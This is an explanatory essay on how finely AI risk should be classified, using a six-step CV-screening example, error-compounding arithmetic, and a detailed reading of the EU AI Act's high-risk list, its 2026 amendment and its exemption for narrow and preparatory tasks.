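# How finely should AI risk be classified? Whole uses, tasks and single steps compared

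## What gets a risk rating: uses, systems, functions, tasks and steps

Risk classification means sorting products or activities by the harm they could cause, so that the more dangerous ones receive more scrutiny. Regulators have long classified medicines and machines this way, and legislators, public agencies and companies now do the same with artificial intelligence (AI). Their schemes differ in strictness and in the size of the thing they rate. A law may rate a whole use of AI, such as hiring. A hospital's safety team may rate each way that one stage of its record-keeping can go wrong, while a company that runs AI agents (programs that carry out long pieces of work with little supervision) may rate every action before the agent takes it. The unit of classification is whatever receives the rating. Choosing it is hard because rating each part of a process separately can miss harm that the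 whole process causes, while a single rating for a large process can be high because of one small part.

### Hazard, harm, risk and tier

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write technical standards, defines harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment. By this definition, an applicant whom software wrongly rejects is not harmed, so rules for AI need a broader one. The European Union's AI Act covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. The safety engineers Leveson and Thomas (2018) use the still broader term "losses", which includes anything that a system's stakeholders find unacceptable to lose.

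ISO/IEC defines a hazard as any potential source of harm. Leveson and Thomas define it more narrowly, as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around the system are bad enough. In their example of a nuclear plant, the hazard is the release of radioactive material. Whether anyone dies also depends on the wind and the distance to the nearest city, which the plant's engineers do not control. The narrower definition is more useful for AI because it separates a hazard from its causes. In hiring software, for example, one hazard is that qualified applicants are missing from the shortlist, and a possible cause is a fault in the part that reads dates.

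Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. *Article 3* in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act defines it in almost the same words as ISO/IEC. A risk tier is a category that carries a fixed set of duties. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* lists the Act's four tiers as unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. A tier is much cruder than a risk because legislators assign kinds of systems to it in advance, and nobody has to estimate the probability of harm from a particular product.

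### One hiring process at five levels of detail

Suppose that an employer screens CVs in six steps, of which software carries out the first five:

1. convert the uploaded files to plain text;
2. remove duplicate applications;
3. extract each applicant's qualifications into a structured record;
4. score each record against the job description;
5. rank the applicants by score;
6. a recruiter reads the top of the list and decides whom to interview.

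Someone who wants to rate this process can choose among at least five units.

| Unit | Meaning | In the CV example |
|---|---|---|
| Use | A purpose in a setting, whatever software serves it | Screening job applicants |
| System | The software as the employer has set it up | Steps 1 to 5, with their model, instructions, scoring scale and permissions |
| Function | One thing the software can do | Matching applicants to a vacancy (steps 3 to 5) |
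| Task | A piece of work with a result of its own, whoever does it | Preparing the applications (steps 1 to 3); choosing whom to interview (steps 4 to 6) |
| Step | A single operation within a task | Converting files to text |

A use is the easiest thing to rate because the rater doesn't need to know how the software works. For the same reason, a file converter and a scoring model get the same rating if they serve the same use.

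Rating the system takes account of the employer's own choices, such as the form of answer the model is asked to give. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on 210 CVs for 14 job roles. They asked for answers in six forms, including pass/fail verdicts, numerical scores and rankings. Scores generally reflected a change in qualifications better than pass/fail verdicts did, while comparisons between applicants shifted with the order in which the model received them. Because the same model can screen better or worse depending on how it is set up, Roy and colleagues treat readiness for use as a property of the configured system.

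Functions and tasks divide the process differently. Extraction (step 3) is part of the matching function in the vendor's catalogue, but part of the recruiter's preparatory task. A vendor who wants extraction rated low-risk will describe it as preparation.

Most people would rate the text conversion step low and the scoring step high. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would broadly do the same, since they treat conversion and duplicate detection as procedural work and scoring as more than procedural. But a low-rated step can cause harm by affecting a high-rated one. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026), Chen and Xiao wrote five versions of a resume for each of 102 invented candidates, changing the presentation but not the qualifications, and had six small open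 models score every version. Changing the presentation altered between 28.5% and 45.6% of the decisions about which of two candidates was better. In a breakdown for one of the models, the version that imitated the garbled layout of a badly converted file altered the most decisions, at 47.2%. Some of those changes will have corrected an earlier mistake, and larger models may be more consistent. Still, an auditor who examined only the converter would find untidy text but would not see its effect on hiring decisions.

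The recruiter's step has the opposite problem, because it looks safe when a human makes the decision. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened CVs alongside simulated AI advice, some of it biased. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* reports that participants chose mostly non-white candidates 50.7% of the time without advice, and 90.7% of the time when the AI recommended non-white candidates. Wilson and colleagues also found that, in some circumstances, even people who thought poorly of the advice could be influenced by it. A rating of step 6 that leaves out step 5 therefore ignores how the AI can influence the recruiter's decision.

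### Two purposes and two kinds of error

People classify risk for two purposes that favour different units. The first is to decide who owes duties. The AI Act places duties on the provider, who develops or markets a system, and on the deployer, who uses it. Both need to know which duties apply to them before the system goes into service. That favours broad units that two lawyers would identify in the same way from a product's documentation.

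The other purpose is to find where a process fails so that somebody can fix it. Engineers have two well-known methods for this. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lists the ways each component or step can go wrong and traces what would follow. Analysts then rate each failure mode to decide which to deal with first. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the losses that people want to prevent and maps the commands and feedback that pass between people, software and organisations. Analysts then look for commands that would be unsafe in some situation, including when every component works as designed.

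A high-risk label can trigger legal duties such as registration, while a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) table helps engineers find which step to fix. Neither can replace the other, and much of the confusion about the "right" level of detail comes from expecting one scheme to do both jobs.

A classification used to assign duties can miss a dangerous system or burden a harmless one, and the two errors hurt different people. If a harmful screening tool is left out of the high tier, the rejected applicants suffer, and most of them will never find out. If a file converter is put in that tier, its vendor pays for documentation and testing that protect nobody. The European Commission accepts some errors of the first kind in its draft, under which a system that meets one of the exemption's conditions may count as posing no significant risk "despite the fact that certain risks might remain".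 The Commission also tries to limit the second kind. In a passage of the draft quoted by the AI-governance vendor Modulos, it aims to spare most systems "unnecessary regulatory burdens".

The size of the unit affects which of the two errors is more likely. If the whole use is rated, the converter gets the same high rating as the scoring model. Rating each step separately spares the converter that rating, even though it may pass on garbled text.

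### From the steps to the whole

Anyone who rates individual steps must eventually assess the whole process. One way is to give the process the rating of its riskiest step. This is quick and works for tiers, which can't be added together. But it doesn't account for the number of steps, so a process with fifty steps, each with a 2% chance of error, gets the same rating as a process with one such step.

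Where the ratings are probabilities, analysts can instead add up the chances of failure. Let each of the five automated steps have a 2% chance of a serious error in any one application, and let the errors be independent, meaning that an error in one step makes an error in another neither likelier nor less likely. A step then goes right with probability 0.98, and all five go right with probability 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 0.98^5, which is about 0.904. The chance of at least one serious error is therefore

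1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 0.096, or 9.6%.

If the employer's limit is 5%, each step is within it, but the process as a whole is well over. Three steps together already exceed the limit, at 5.9%. To keep all five together under 5%, the employer would have to hold each step to about 1%. A limit that applies to each step is also easy to evade, because dividing the process into smaller steps brings each one under the limit without changing the outcome for applicants.

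The chance of success falls as chains get longer. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) applies the same formula to AI agents and finds that 99% accuracy per step leaves a 90.4% chance of success over ten steps and 36.6% over a hundred. The 2% figure for the scoring step is not especially pessimistic. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of CVs in which one applicant was clearly better qualified, by adding or removing qualifications named in the job description. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from the AI company Anthropic, picked the better applicant in 96% of pairs, and many of the other models tested did worse.

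The weak assumption in this calculation is that errors are independent, and its effect depends on how the engineers measured the 2% error rate. If they tested each step on correct input, 9.6% is still the right share of applications with at least one error, because the chance that everything goes right is the product of each step's chance of success given success so far. But the figure doesn't show how errors multiply after the first. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a simple model of this for language models that reason in steps. Earlier mistakes stay in the text the model works from, and the chance of failure grows at each step by a factor of 1 + c, where c is the strength of that effect. With c set arbitrarily at 0.5, a 2% chance of failure at step one becomes about 10% at step five. Among 1,000 applications, about 96 would still contain an error,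 but the total number of errors would rise from 100 to about 264. The formula is a rough aid to intuition, and nobody has fitted it to a hiring process.

Errors that travel this way are also hard to spot. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) follows a false cost figure, $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion, through a chain of AI agents. Each agent receives only the previous agent's text and has no source to check it against.

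If the engineers counted errors in the running process, with whatever input each step received, one badly scanned CV may cause an error at every step. If the same 2% of CVs fail at every step, only 2% of applicants are affected, but if no CV has more than one error, 10% are. The figure of 9.6%, which assumes independent errors, is near the top of that range and may well overstate how many applicants are affected. It also understates how badly they are affected if the same 2% fail at every step.

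Assuming that errors are independent does the most harm when one step is supposed to catch another's mistakes. A recruiter who would notice nine out of ten wrong scores cuts a 2% error rate to 0.2%. If the score sways her so much that she notices only one in ten, the rate falls only to 1.8%. The experiment by Wilson and colleagues doesn't give a catch rate, but it makes the 0.2% figure hard to defend.

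Different employers' systems can also make the same mistakes. This risk arises above every level of the ladder, so an employer could miss it even after rating its own system carefully. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of the same applicants. With 20 firms choosing independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a varied set, around 20% got none. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten models before and after post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Post-training made the models better at picking applicants on their skills and experience, but it also made them agree more, and the share of applicants whom every model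 rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%.

The remaining option is to set the step ratings aside and assess the combined effect of the steps. The European Commission does this in its draft for systems that a provider has split into modules. If the modules' joint output materially influences a decision about a person, they count as one system, even if some of them would be exempt on their own.

The best argument for a fresh assessment is that some failures do not originate in any single step. Leveson and Thomas list the conditions under which analysts can safely combine separate results, including that the parts work independently, behave the same alone as together, and have no feedback loops connecting them. They then describe accidents in which those conditions did not hold. In one, the Mars Polar Lander's engines shut down 40 metres above the surface even though no part had broken. The legs had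 produced false signals as they unfolded, which was normal for them, and the software, following its instructions, treated the signals as a landing.

Chains of language models lose information in a comparable way. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran mathematics problems through four-stage pipelines and changed only what each stage received. One small model, gemma-3-12B, solved 15.0% of the problems when each later stage received only the previous stage's output, and 55.5% when each stage also received the original question. Much of the loss arose where a stage reduced the problem to a list of quantities. In a three-stage version, telling that stage to keep the relationships between the quantities cut the loss from 36.5 percentage points to 7. Step 3 of the CV example also produces lists. "Python, team leader, eight years" may be accurate, but it doesn't show the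 scoring model whether the eight years were spent leading a team or writing Python.

A fresh assessment would catch this, because the assessor runs whole CVs through the process and checks who is shortlisted. It takes more work than arithmetic, and someone has to repeat it whenever a step changes. The assessor also needs access to the entire process, so if the converter comes from one vendor and the scoring model from another, only the employer can run the test.

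## The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems by their purpose. Legislators drew up a list of high-risk uses in advance, and each provider compares its system's purpose with that list. If the purpose is listed, the system is normally high-risk, however well it works. A provider can therefore classify CV-screening software before building it, with much less information than an employer would get by running whole CVs through the finished system.

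### Four tiers and two routes to high risk

The Act bans the practices in its top tier, such as social scoring by governments. High-risk systems are legal but subject to many duties. The main duty in the limited-risk tier is disclosure. People must be able to tell that they are dealing with a chatbot, and synthetic images and text must be marked as AI-generated. Providers of all other AI systems have almost no duties under the Act. The tiers can overlap, so a chatbot that interviews job applicants may be high-risk and also need a notice that it is AI.

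Article 6 contains two routes into the high-risk tier. The product route, Article 6(1), covers AI that is itself a product, or a safety component of a product, regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. These laws cover toys, lifts, gas appliances, medical devices and many other products. The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it against the safety law before it goes on sale. Whether a medical device needs this assessment depends on the device's own risk class.

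The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain both routes to high-risk classification with worked examples. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they would rule out some easy ways to avoid the high-risk tier. For example, certain product laws let a manufacturer who follows official standards skip assessment by an outside body. According to the Commission, taking that option does not change the tier of the AI inside the product.

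The list route, Article 6(2), classifies a system as high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Each area contains a short list of uses. Under employment, for instance, the uses are recruiting or selecting people and managing them at work. A system that falls within an area but whose purpose is not listed cannot be high-risk by this route. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. A provider whose system is on the list may still claim the exemption in Article 6(3) for narrow or preparatory tasks.

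Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must manage its risks, check the training and testing data, write technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The system must also meet accuracy and cybersecurity requirements and pass a conformity assessment. For the uses in Annex III, providers generally carry out this assessment themselves, and only biometric systems may need an outside body. The provider must keep monitoring the system after the sale, and some deployers must assess its effect on fundamental rights.

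None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer's screening tool that goes on sale in November 2027 is therefore exempt from duties that an identical tool launched in January 2028 must meet.

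Under the same amendment, AI in machines will now get its requirements mainly through the EU's machinery law. The Commission has to write them into that law in time for August 2028, and the level of protection is supposed to stay the same.

### How the stated purpose fixes the rating

The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as described in the instructions, sales material, provider's statements and technical documentation. The provider therefore writes most of the evidence for its system's risk rating, and also assigns that rating, under the supervision of national market surveillance authorities. Even foreseeable misuse falls outside the intended purpose.

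Under this arrangement, a vendor could delete the word "hiring" from its terms and keep selling to recruiters. Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines addresses this weakness. If a vendor presents a tool that summarises and ranks documents as useful to any department and sets no consistent limits, the tool's purpose includes high-risk uses, particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. The European Commission accepts a limit only if it is clear, concrete and consistent across all the vendor's materials, so excluding hiring in the terms of service is not enough if the sales page shows a recruiter ranking applicants.

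The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads paragraph 12 as presuming that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes unless the provider has taken clear steps to exclude them. It thinks this may set a high bar, because many providers of general-purpose AI mention recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions in their marketing. That seems right, but a vendor can leave the high-risk tier by editing every brochure and contract, without changing the system itself. This reduces the risk to applicants only if customers respect the new limit.

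Customers who ignore the limit may take on the duties themselves. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's obligations. The July amendment requires the original provider to help with documents and technical access, unless it clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. An employer could then owe full technical documentation for software it did not write, with no right under Article 25 to the vendor's help. It is not yet settled whether pasting CVs into a general chatbot changes its intended purpose, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

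Adding a human does not lower the rating either. Paragraph 70 of the draft says that only the intended purpose matters under Article 6(2), and the European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change that purpose. A tool for scoring job applicants has the same purpose when a recruiter makes the final decision. The experiment by Wilson and colleagues supports this rule, since biased advice shifted the choices of the people making the decisions. Human involvement can count only as evidence for the Article 6(3) exemption.

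Whether a system is on the list also depends on whom it assesses. The list covers software that scores the creditworthiness of individuals, but not of companies. The European Commission applies this distinction even to a business owner who personally backs a loan to her company. A check on her creditworthiness stays off the list because the company is the main beneficiary of the credit. But a wrong score could hurt her as badly as it would hurt someone applying for a personal loan.

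### Safety components and the gas-appliance example

Purpose is only half of the test on the product route. The Act originally defined a safety component as one that fulfilled a safety function, or whose failure endangered the health and safety of persons or property. It did not define "safety function". According to the amendment's recitals, this left providers unsure and risked making too many systems high-risk.

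The European Union kept both halves of the definition and added three provisions. A component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. A new Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Article 6(1b) reverses this exclusion for any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

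The draft guidelines, which appeared before the amendment became law and quote the old definition, contain a good test case. A household gas appliance has an AI system that adjusts combustion to save energy. Under the new rules the analysis runs as follows:

1. The purpose is to use less gas. Saving energy is not a safety function.
2. Performance optimisation is among the functions that Article 6(1a) excludes, so the system appears to be exempt.
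3. Article 6(1b) makes the consequences of failure decisive. If the appliance's design allows a fault in the AI to cause carbon monoxide, a fire or an explosion, the AI is a safety component after all.
4. If gas-appliance law also requires a third-party assessment of the appliance, the AI is high-risk.

The European Commission reached the same answer in its draft under the old wording. It contrasted this system with one that only plans heating times around a family's habits, where a failure means a cold house or a higher bill. That scheduler was outside the definition before the amendment and still is. For gas appliances, the amendment mostly makes explicit what the Commission already thought. It may make a difference where only property is at risk, because the definition refers to danger to "persons or property", whereas Article 6(1b) refers only to health and safety. A manufacturer could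 argue that an optimiser that might wreck the boiler but could not injure anyone now falls under the exclusion.

The two halves of the definition require different evidence. To show what a component is for, the provider points to its instructions and sales material, which it largely controls. To show what happens when the component fails, the European Commission looks to the system's architecture and its "failure modes and effects", the subject of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A manufacturer can't place the combustion software in a tier without studying how one part of the appliance can fail, so this part of the classification depends on quite detailed engineering even though the label is very broad.

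Annex III has no such safeguard, except in critical infrastructure, where the listed uses also involve safety components. Hiring software is high-risk because of its purpose, regardless of how it might fail. The file converter from the CV example could garble a CV's layout, and Chen and Xiao found that a garbled layout can change which candidate a model prefers. But if a vendor sells the converter on its own as a general office tool, and its documents consistently describe it that way, Annex III has no failure test that would make it high-risk.

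Legislators have since written a rule based on more than a system's intended purpose. Apps that produce fake nude pictures of real people spread while the Act was coming into force, and image generators fitted none of the eight areas. In July 2026 the European Union banned such systems, with effect from 2 December 2026. The ban covers systems intended for this use. It also covers systems whose design makes such pictures a foreseeable and reproducible result, if the provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place. A disclaimer alone does not protect a provider in the second case, because the test includes what the system can readily do.

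### How well the list sorts real systems

The high-risk duties don't apply yet, so the evidence comes from attempts to classify systems under the rules, not from enforcement. The earliest large attempt, *AI Act* (2023) by the German initiative appliedAI, was made while the law was still a draft. It covered 106 systems from a public library of business uses, with about ten each from departments such as purchasing, marketing and human resources. The study checked whether each system was AI in the legal sense, whether the law applied, whether the use was banned, and whether it was high-risk. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not classify the other 40%, so the real share of high-risk systems in the sample could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

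The share of unclear cases varied by business function. In human resources, nine of the ten systems were clearly high-risk, and in marketing and sales, 13 of 14 were clearly low-risk. In accounting and finance, seven of ten were unclear. Much of the uncertainty came from terms such as "critical infrastructure" and "safety component". For example, software that predicts when a machine needs maintenance is often not part of the machine, so appliedAI could not tell where the system ended. It also could not tell whether software in a dangerous role still counted if a backup would take over. The gas-appliance example partly answers this second question, because the result there depends on whether the product's design lets a fault become dangerous.

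*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, from the appliedAI Institute for Europe, is a much larger study and covers the final Act, though not the 2026 amendment or the draft guidelines. It uses descriptions of 2,451 uses, collected from the websites and product material of 628 German start-ups. Five language models from 2024 and 2025 voted on the tier of each use, and two human reviewers checked the results. Each start-up then received the tier of its riskiest use. The institute left out 69 start-ups that it could not classify. Of the other 559, 25.4% were high-risk, 26.3% had transparency duties and 48.3% were low-risk. The table includes the unclear cases to make the two studies easier to compare.

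| | appliedAI | appliedAI Institute for Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Unit counted | 106 business systems | 628 start-ups, each by its riskiest use |
| Rules applied | Drafts from 2021 and 2022 | The Act before its 2026 amendment |
| High-risk | 19 (18%) | 142 (23%) |
| Transparency duties | Not a separate class | 147 (23%) |
| Low-risk | 44 (42%) | 270 (43%) |
| Unclear | 42 (40%) | 69 (11%) |
| Possibly banned | 1 (1%) | 0 |

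The share of unclear cases fell from 40% to 11%. The final text of the law may explain part of the drop, but the samples and methods differ too much to say how much. Most of the cases that remained unclear depended on context or on missing details. For example, one start-up's battery-analysis software might be high-risk if it performed a safety function. Even among the cases that the appliedAI Institute for Europe could classify, the same technique often fell into different risk tiers in different settings. Predictive maintenance may be lower-risk for factory machines and high-risk for wind turbines. A shift planner might be low-risk if it uses expected customer numbers, and high-risk if it uses the characteristics of individual employees.

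The institute concludes that the Commission was wrong to estimate in 2021 that only 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk, at least as far as German start-ups go. Its numbers don't establish this, because the Commission was counting applications and the institute was counting companies. The start-ups had nearly four uses each, and one high-risk use was enough to put a whole start-up in the high tier. If each of the 142 high-risk start-ups had just one such use, the share of high-risk uses would be

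142 / 2,451 ≈ 0.058, or about 6%,

which is near the bottom of the Commission's range. If most of their uses were high-risk, the share could be well above 15%. The institute also ignored the Article 6(3) exemption, which would move some uses down.

When reviewers checked the models' ratings, they moved 55 of the 197 start-ups in the high tier, more than a quarter, to a lower one. They moved only one start-up up, from low-risk to transparency duties. The reviewers saw the models' answers before settling on their own, so the overall agreement of 89.6% probably overstates the models' accuracy. Still, the corrections show that the models, working from a short public description, tended to rate risk too high.

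*Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) examines how people who build AI systems apply the Act's rules, which neither of the other studies shows. The researchers, from the Technical University of Munich and Siemens, turned the rules into a web-based questionnaire with definitions and examples, and tested it at a company with more than 100,000 employees. They watched 11 employees use it on real projects, including software that spots fights on train cameras, and then had 67 others use it alone. Of those 67, 21 had difficulty with particular questions. Nine mentioned the question about Annex I, which they can answer only if they know whether any of some 20 product laws requires a third-party assessment. Of the observed employees who later answered a survey, only half felt confident using the tool without help.

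Schnitzer and colleagues did not measure how often participants chose the right tier, but they saw several make mistakes. One question in the tool was whether a system was intended for a banned practice, and several participants considered how somebody might misuse it. They were thinking about what could go wrong, as engineers are trained to, but the question was about purpose. Participants also struggled with systems that had many functions or were still in development, because these had no single purpose to state. All the participants worked for one employer, and a small firm without in-house lawyers might find the task harder.

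### The case for coarse tiers

The main argument for a coarse scheme is legal certainty. The vendor of a CV scorer only has to recognise that it is selling software for choosing applicants, and the classification is the same in every member state. The studies partly support this argument. In appliedAI's sample, the list worked best in human resources, where it names a familiar kind of decision about people. Doubts centred on safety components and critical infrastructure, where providers must know how a product works and which other laws apply to it. A scheme that rated every function or step would require every provider to answer questions of that sort.

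Coarse tiers also let providers classify a system before launch. The European Commission expects providers to assess the intended use before a system goes on the market, and a high-risk system must meet the requirements from that moment. The provider then knows the system's purpose but has no failure rates from real use. Waiting for that data before rating the system would leave the first users unprotected. In hiring, the data might never arrive, because rejected applicants seldom learn that software made a mistake.

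Classifying whole uses also makes supervision easier. An official can compare a vendor's contract with its website in an afternoon, without a laboratory or access to the model. If the website shows ranked job applicants, the official has good evidence of the system's purpose. Step-by-step ratings would require technical staff, who would have to check again whenever the vendor replaced a component. Even the present scheme may strain the authorities. The appliedAI Institute for Europe expects German regulators to face more high-risk systems than they planned for and wants them to have more legal and technical expertise.

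The objection to all this is that one label covers systems with very different failure points. The 2023 study includes HAPPYCAR, a car-rental comparison site that asked applicants for a one-minute video and used Retorio's software to produce a personality profile from it. appliedAI rated the system high-risk because it evaluates job applicants, which would make a CV scorer high-risk too. But the video tool might misread a face or a voice, while the CV scorer might drop a line of text or score certain layouts higher. The label does not help anyone find either fault. Complying with the high-risk rules can also be expensive. A 2021 study for the Commission, quoted by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, put first-year compliance at €216,000 to €319,000 for one product in a firm of 50 people. Such estimates are rough, but a firm pays for much of this work however many weak points its system has.

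There is a reasonable answer to this objection for systems in the high tier. The Act requires each provider to study the risks of its own system, so the label only has to show which providers have that duty, not what the fault is. The objection is harder to answer for systems outside the tier, whose providers have no such duty under the Act. Almost half of the start-ups that the institute could classify were in the low-risk group. If one of them sells a component with a fault that spoils somebody else's hiring decisions, the coarse rating gives it no legal reason to look for the fault.

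## The EU AI Act's exemption for narrow and preparatory tasks

Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts a system from the high-risk tier, even if Annex III lists its purpose, when it carries out only certain limited tasks, such as sorting documents before a person assesses them. The Act otherwise classifies whole uses, so the exemption adds a finer unit of classification. For example, Annex III places both software that files job applications by vacancy and software that scores the applicants in the high-risk tier because both serve recruitment, but the exemption takes the filing software out of that tier.

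### The test and its four conditions

*Article 6* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption applies if the provider intends the system to do any one of four things:

- (a) perform a narrow procedural task;
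- (b) improve the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- (c) detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- (d) perform a preparatory task for an assessment in one of the listed uses.

All four conditions for the exemption are based on the idea of material influence. Recital 53, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, describes this as an effect on the substance of a decision, and so on its outcome, whether a person or a machine decides. Whether New York City's hiring law, discussed in the next section, applies to a tool also depends on how much the tool influences a decision.

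In its draft guidelines, the European Commission explains that a provider who meets one condition does not also have to show that the remaining risk is small. The provider does not have to measure an error rate, because the exemption depends on the kind of task. Two file converters are therefore treated the same even if one corrupts a fifth of its files. But the Commission also wants the conditions interpreted narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights, and it wants providers to read them in light of the ban on material influence. These instructions are hard to combine. A provider may reasonably believe that a task among the Commission's examples is exempt, and an authority may reply that the task influences outcomes in this particular product.

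The exemption frees both the provider and the employers or agencies that use the system from the high-risk duties. It covers only the uses listed in Annex III, so the maker of a gas appliance cannot claim it for AI that counts as a safety component.

The narrow procedural task is the most concrete of the conditions. Recital 53 gives three examples: turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories, and detecting duplicates. The European Commission adds a system that sorts school applications by the grade applied for, one that spots incomplete forms so that staff can return them, and one that processes visa files. The visa system may scan documents, convert them to text, file them in fixed folders such as "travel itinerary" and mark exact duplicates. It loses the exemption if it judges the information, whether by labelling a document "useful" or "less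 useful", hiding one, ranking them in a way that evaluates them, or suggesting a next step.

Under condition (b), a person must finish an activity and produce a result before the system is used, and the system may then refine that result without materially changing it. Recital 53 mentions software that improves a text somebody has already drafted. The European Commission would also allow software that flags contradictions in finished work, links its conclusions to the evidence or converts it into an accessible format. Software that checks a human decision and offers a substantially different one is outside the condition. The Commission adds that an improvement should not change the rights or economic position of anyone affected, which is hard to reconcile with allowing software to flag contradictions. If a flag leads an official to recount a claimant's children, the claimant's benefit may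 change. Presumably the Commission means that the system itself may not make the change.

Condition (c) allows AI a larger part than the other conditions do. The system may compare a finished human assessment with earlier ones, and a person may then revise the assessment because of what it found. Recital 53 gives the example of software that looks for anomalies in a teacher's grading. The European Commission sets three limits. First, the human assessment must be complete. Second, the system may only compare, so it may not infer criteria from old decisions and propose a new result. By that reasoning, a tool that told the teacher what mark past grading implied could not qualify. Third, the person who reviews the case must consider everything that went into the original assessment as well as the system's finding, so the system must give information about the discrepancy and not just a warning.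 A quality-control tool that examines a public agency's completed eligibility checks could qualify.

A preparatory task comes before the assessment, whereas a narrow procedural task may also take place during it. Recital 53 mentions indexing, searching, processing and linking, and requires the possible effect on the later assessment to be very low. The European Commission considers the task's role in the process and how close it is to the final human decision. In its example, giving a benefits official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines is preparatory because the system does not analyse the claimant's case. Making a specific recommendation or evaluating the case is not preparatory, even if an official makes the final decision.

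Many tools fall between those two examples. A summary of one applicant's CV concerns a specific case, so it isn't the general information the Commission has in mind, but it need not include a verdict on the applicant. Search tools are even harder to classify, because Recital 53 lists searching as preparatory, but search engines normally put the best matches first, and the Commission treats ranking as more than procedural. A recruiter who searches a database of applicants for "Java, Munich, five years" and reads the first page of results has used a ranking of people, whatever the vendor calls it. The vendor would have a much stronger claim to the exemption if the tool listed every matching CV alphabetically.

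### The bar on profiling

A listed system that meets one of the four conditions is still high-risk if it profiles people. The AI Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as performance at work, reliability or economic situation. Processing by an AI system is always automated, so the provider only has to establish whether the system uses personal data and whether its purpose is to evaluate a person.

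The European Commission does not regard every use of personal data as profiling. Grouping people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling if the system draws no conclusions about them. A customs system that estimates whether a shipment breaks the rules does not carry out profiling, because it assesses goods, even though it uses information about the companies behind them.

The bar on exempting systems that profile people also protects people other than the applicants or claimants at the centre of a listed use. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool compares hiring decisions with earlier ones to find departures from company policy, which could fit condition (c). But the tool also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. This is profiling, so the provider cannot claim the exemption.

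The Act's bar on exempting systems that profile people settles most of the difficult cases in recruitment. Software that predicts how well an applicant would do the job is evaluating a person, so it cannot be exempt, even if the vendor argues that its score is only preparatory because a recruiter makes the decision. The bar is less help with software that extracts or summarises information, because the vendor can say that it only repeats what applicants wrote about themselves.

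### The six CV-screening steps

Suppose a different vendor sold each automated step of the CV example to recruiters as a separate product, and each vendor applied the test only to its own product.

| Step | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Convert files to text | Exempt | It changes only the format, like the conversion in the visa example |
| 2. Remove duplicates | Probably exempt | Recital 53 names duplicate detection, but removal can hide a document |
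| 3. Extract qualifications | Probably exempt | It turns unstructured data into structured data, if it infers nothing about the applicant |
| 4. Score each record | High-risk | It evaluates people, which is profiling |
| 5. Rank the applicants | High-risk | It orders people by an evaluation |
| 6. Recruiter decides | No rating | A person does this step, so there is no AI system to classify |

Step 2 is riskier than the visa system in the Commission's example, because it deletes exact duplicates, while the visa system marks them and leaves them in the file. If an applicant sends a corrected CV an hour after the first, software that treats the second as a duplicate deletes the correct version. A cautious vendor would mark the duplicates and leave the deletion to the recruiter.

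The answer for step 3 depends on how much the software infers. Copying "team leader, 2016 to 2024" into a table changes only the structure of the data. Adding a field for seniority, or rating the applicant's Python at four out of five, is a judgement about a person and very likely profiling. A catalogue might list both products as "CV parsing", so the function's name isn't enough to determine its risk rating.

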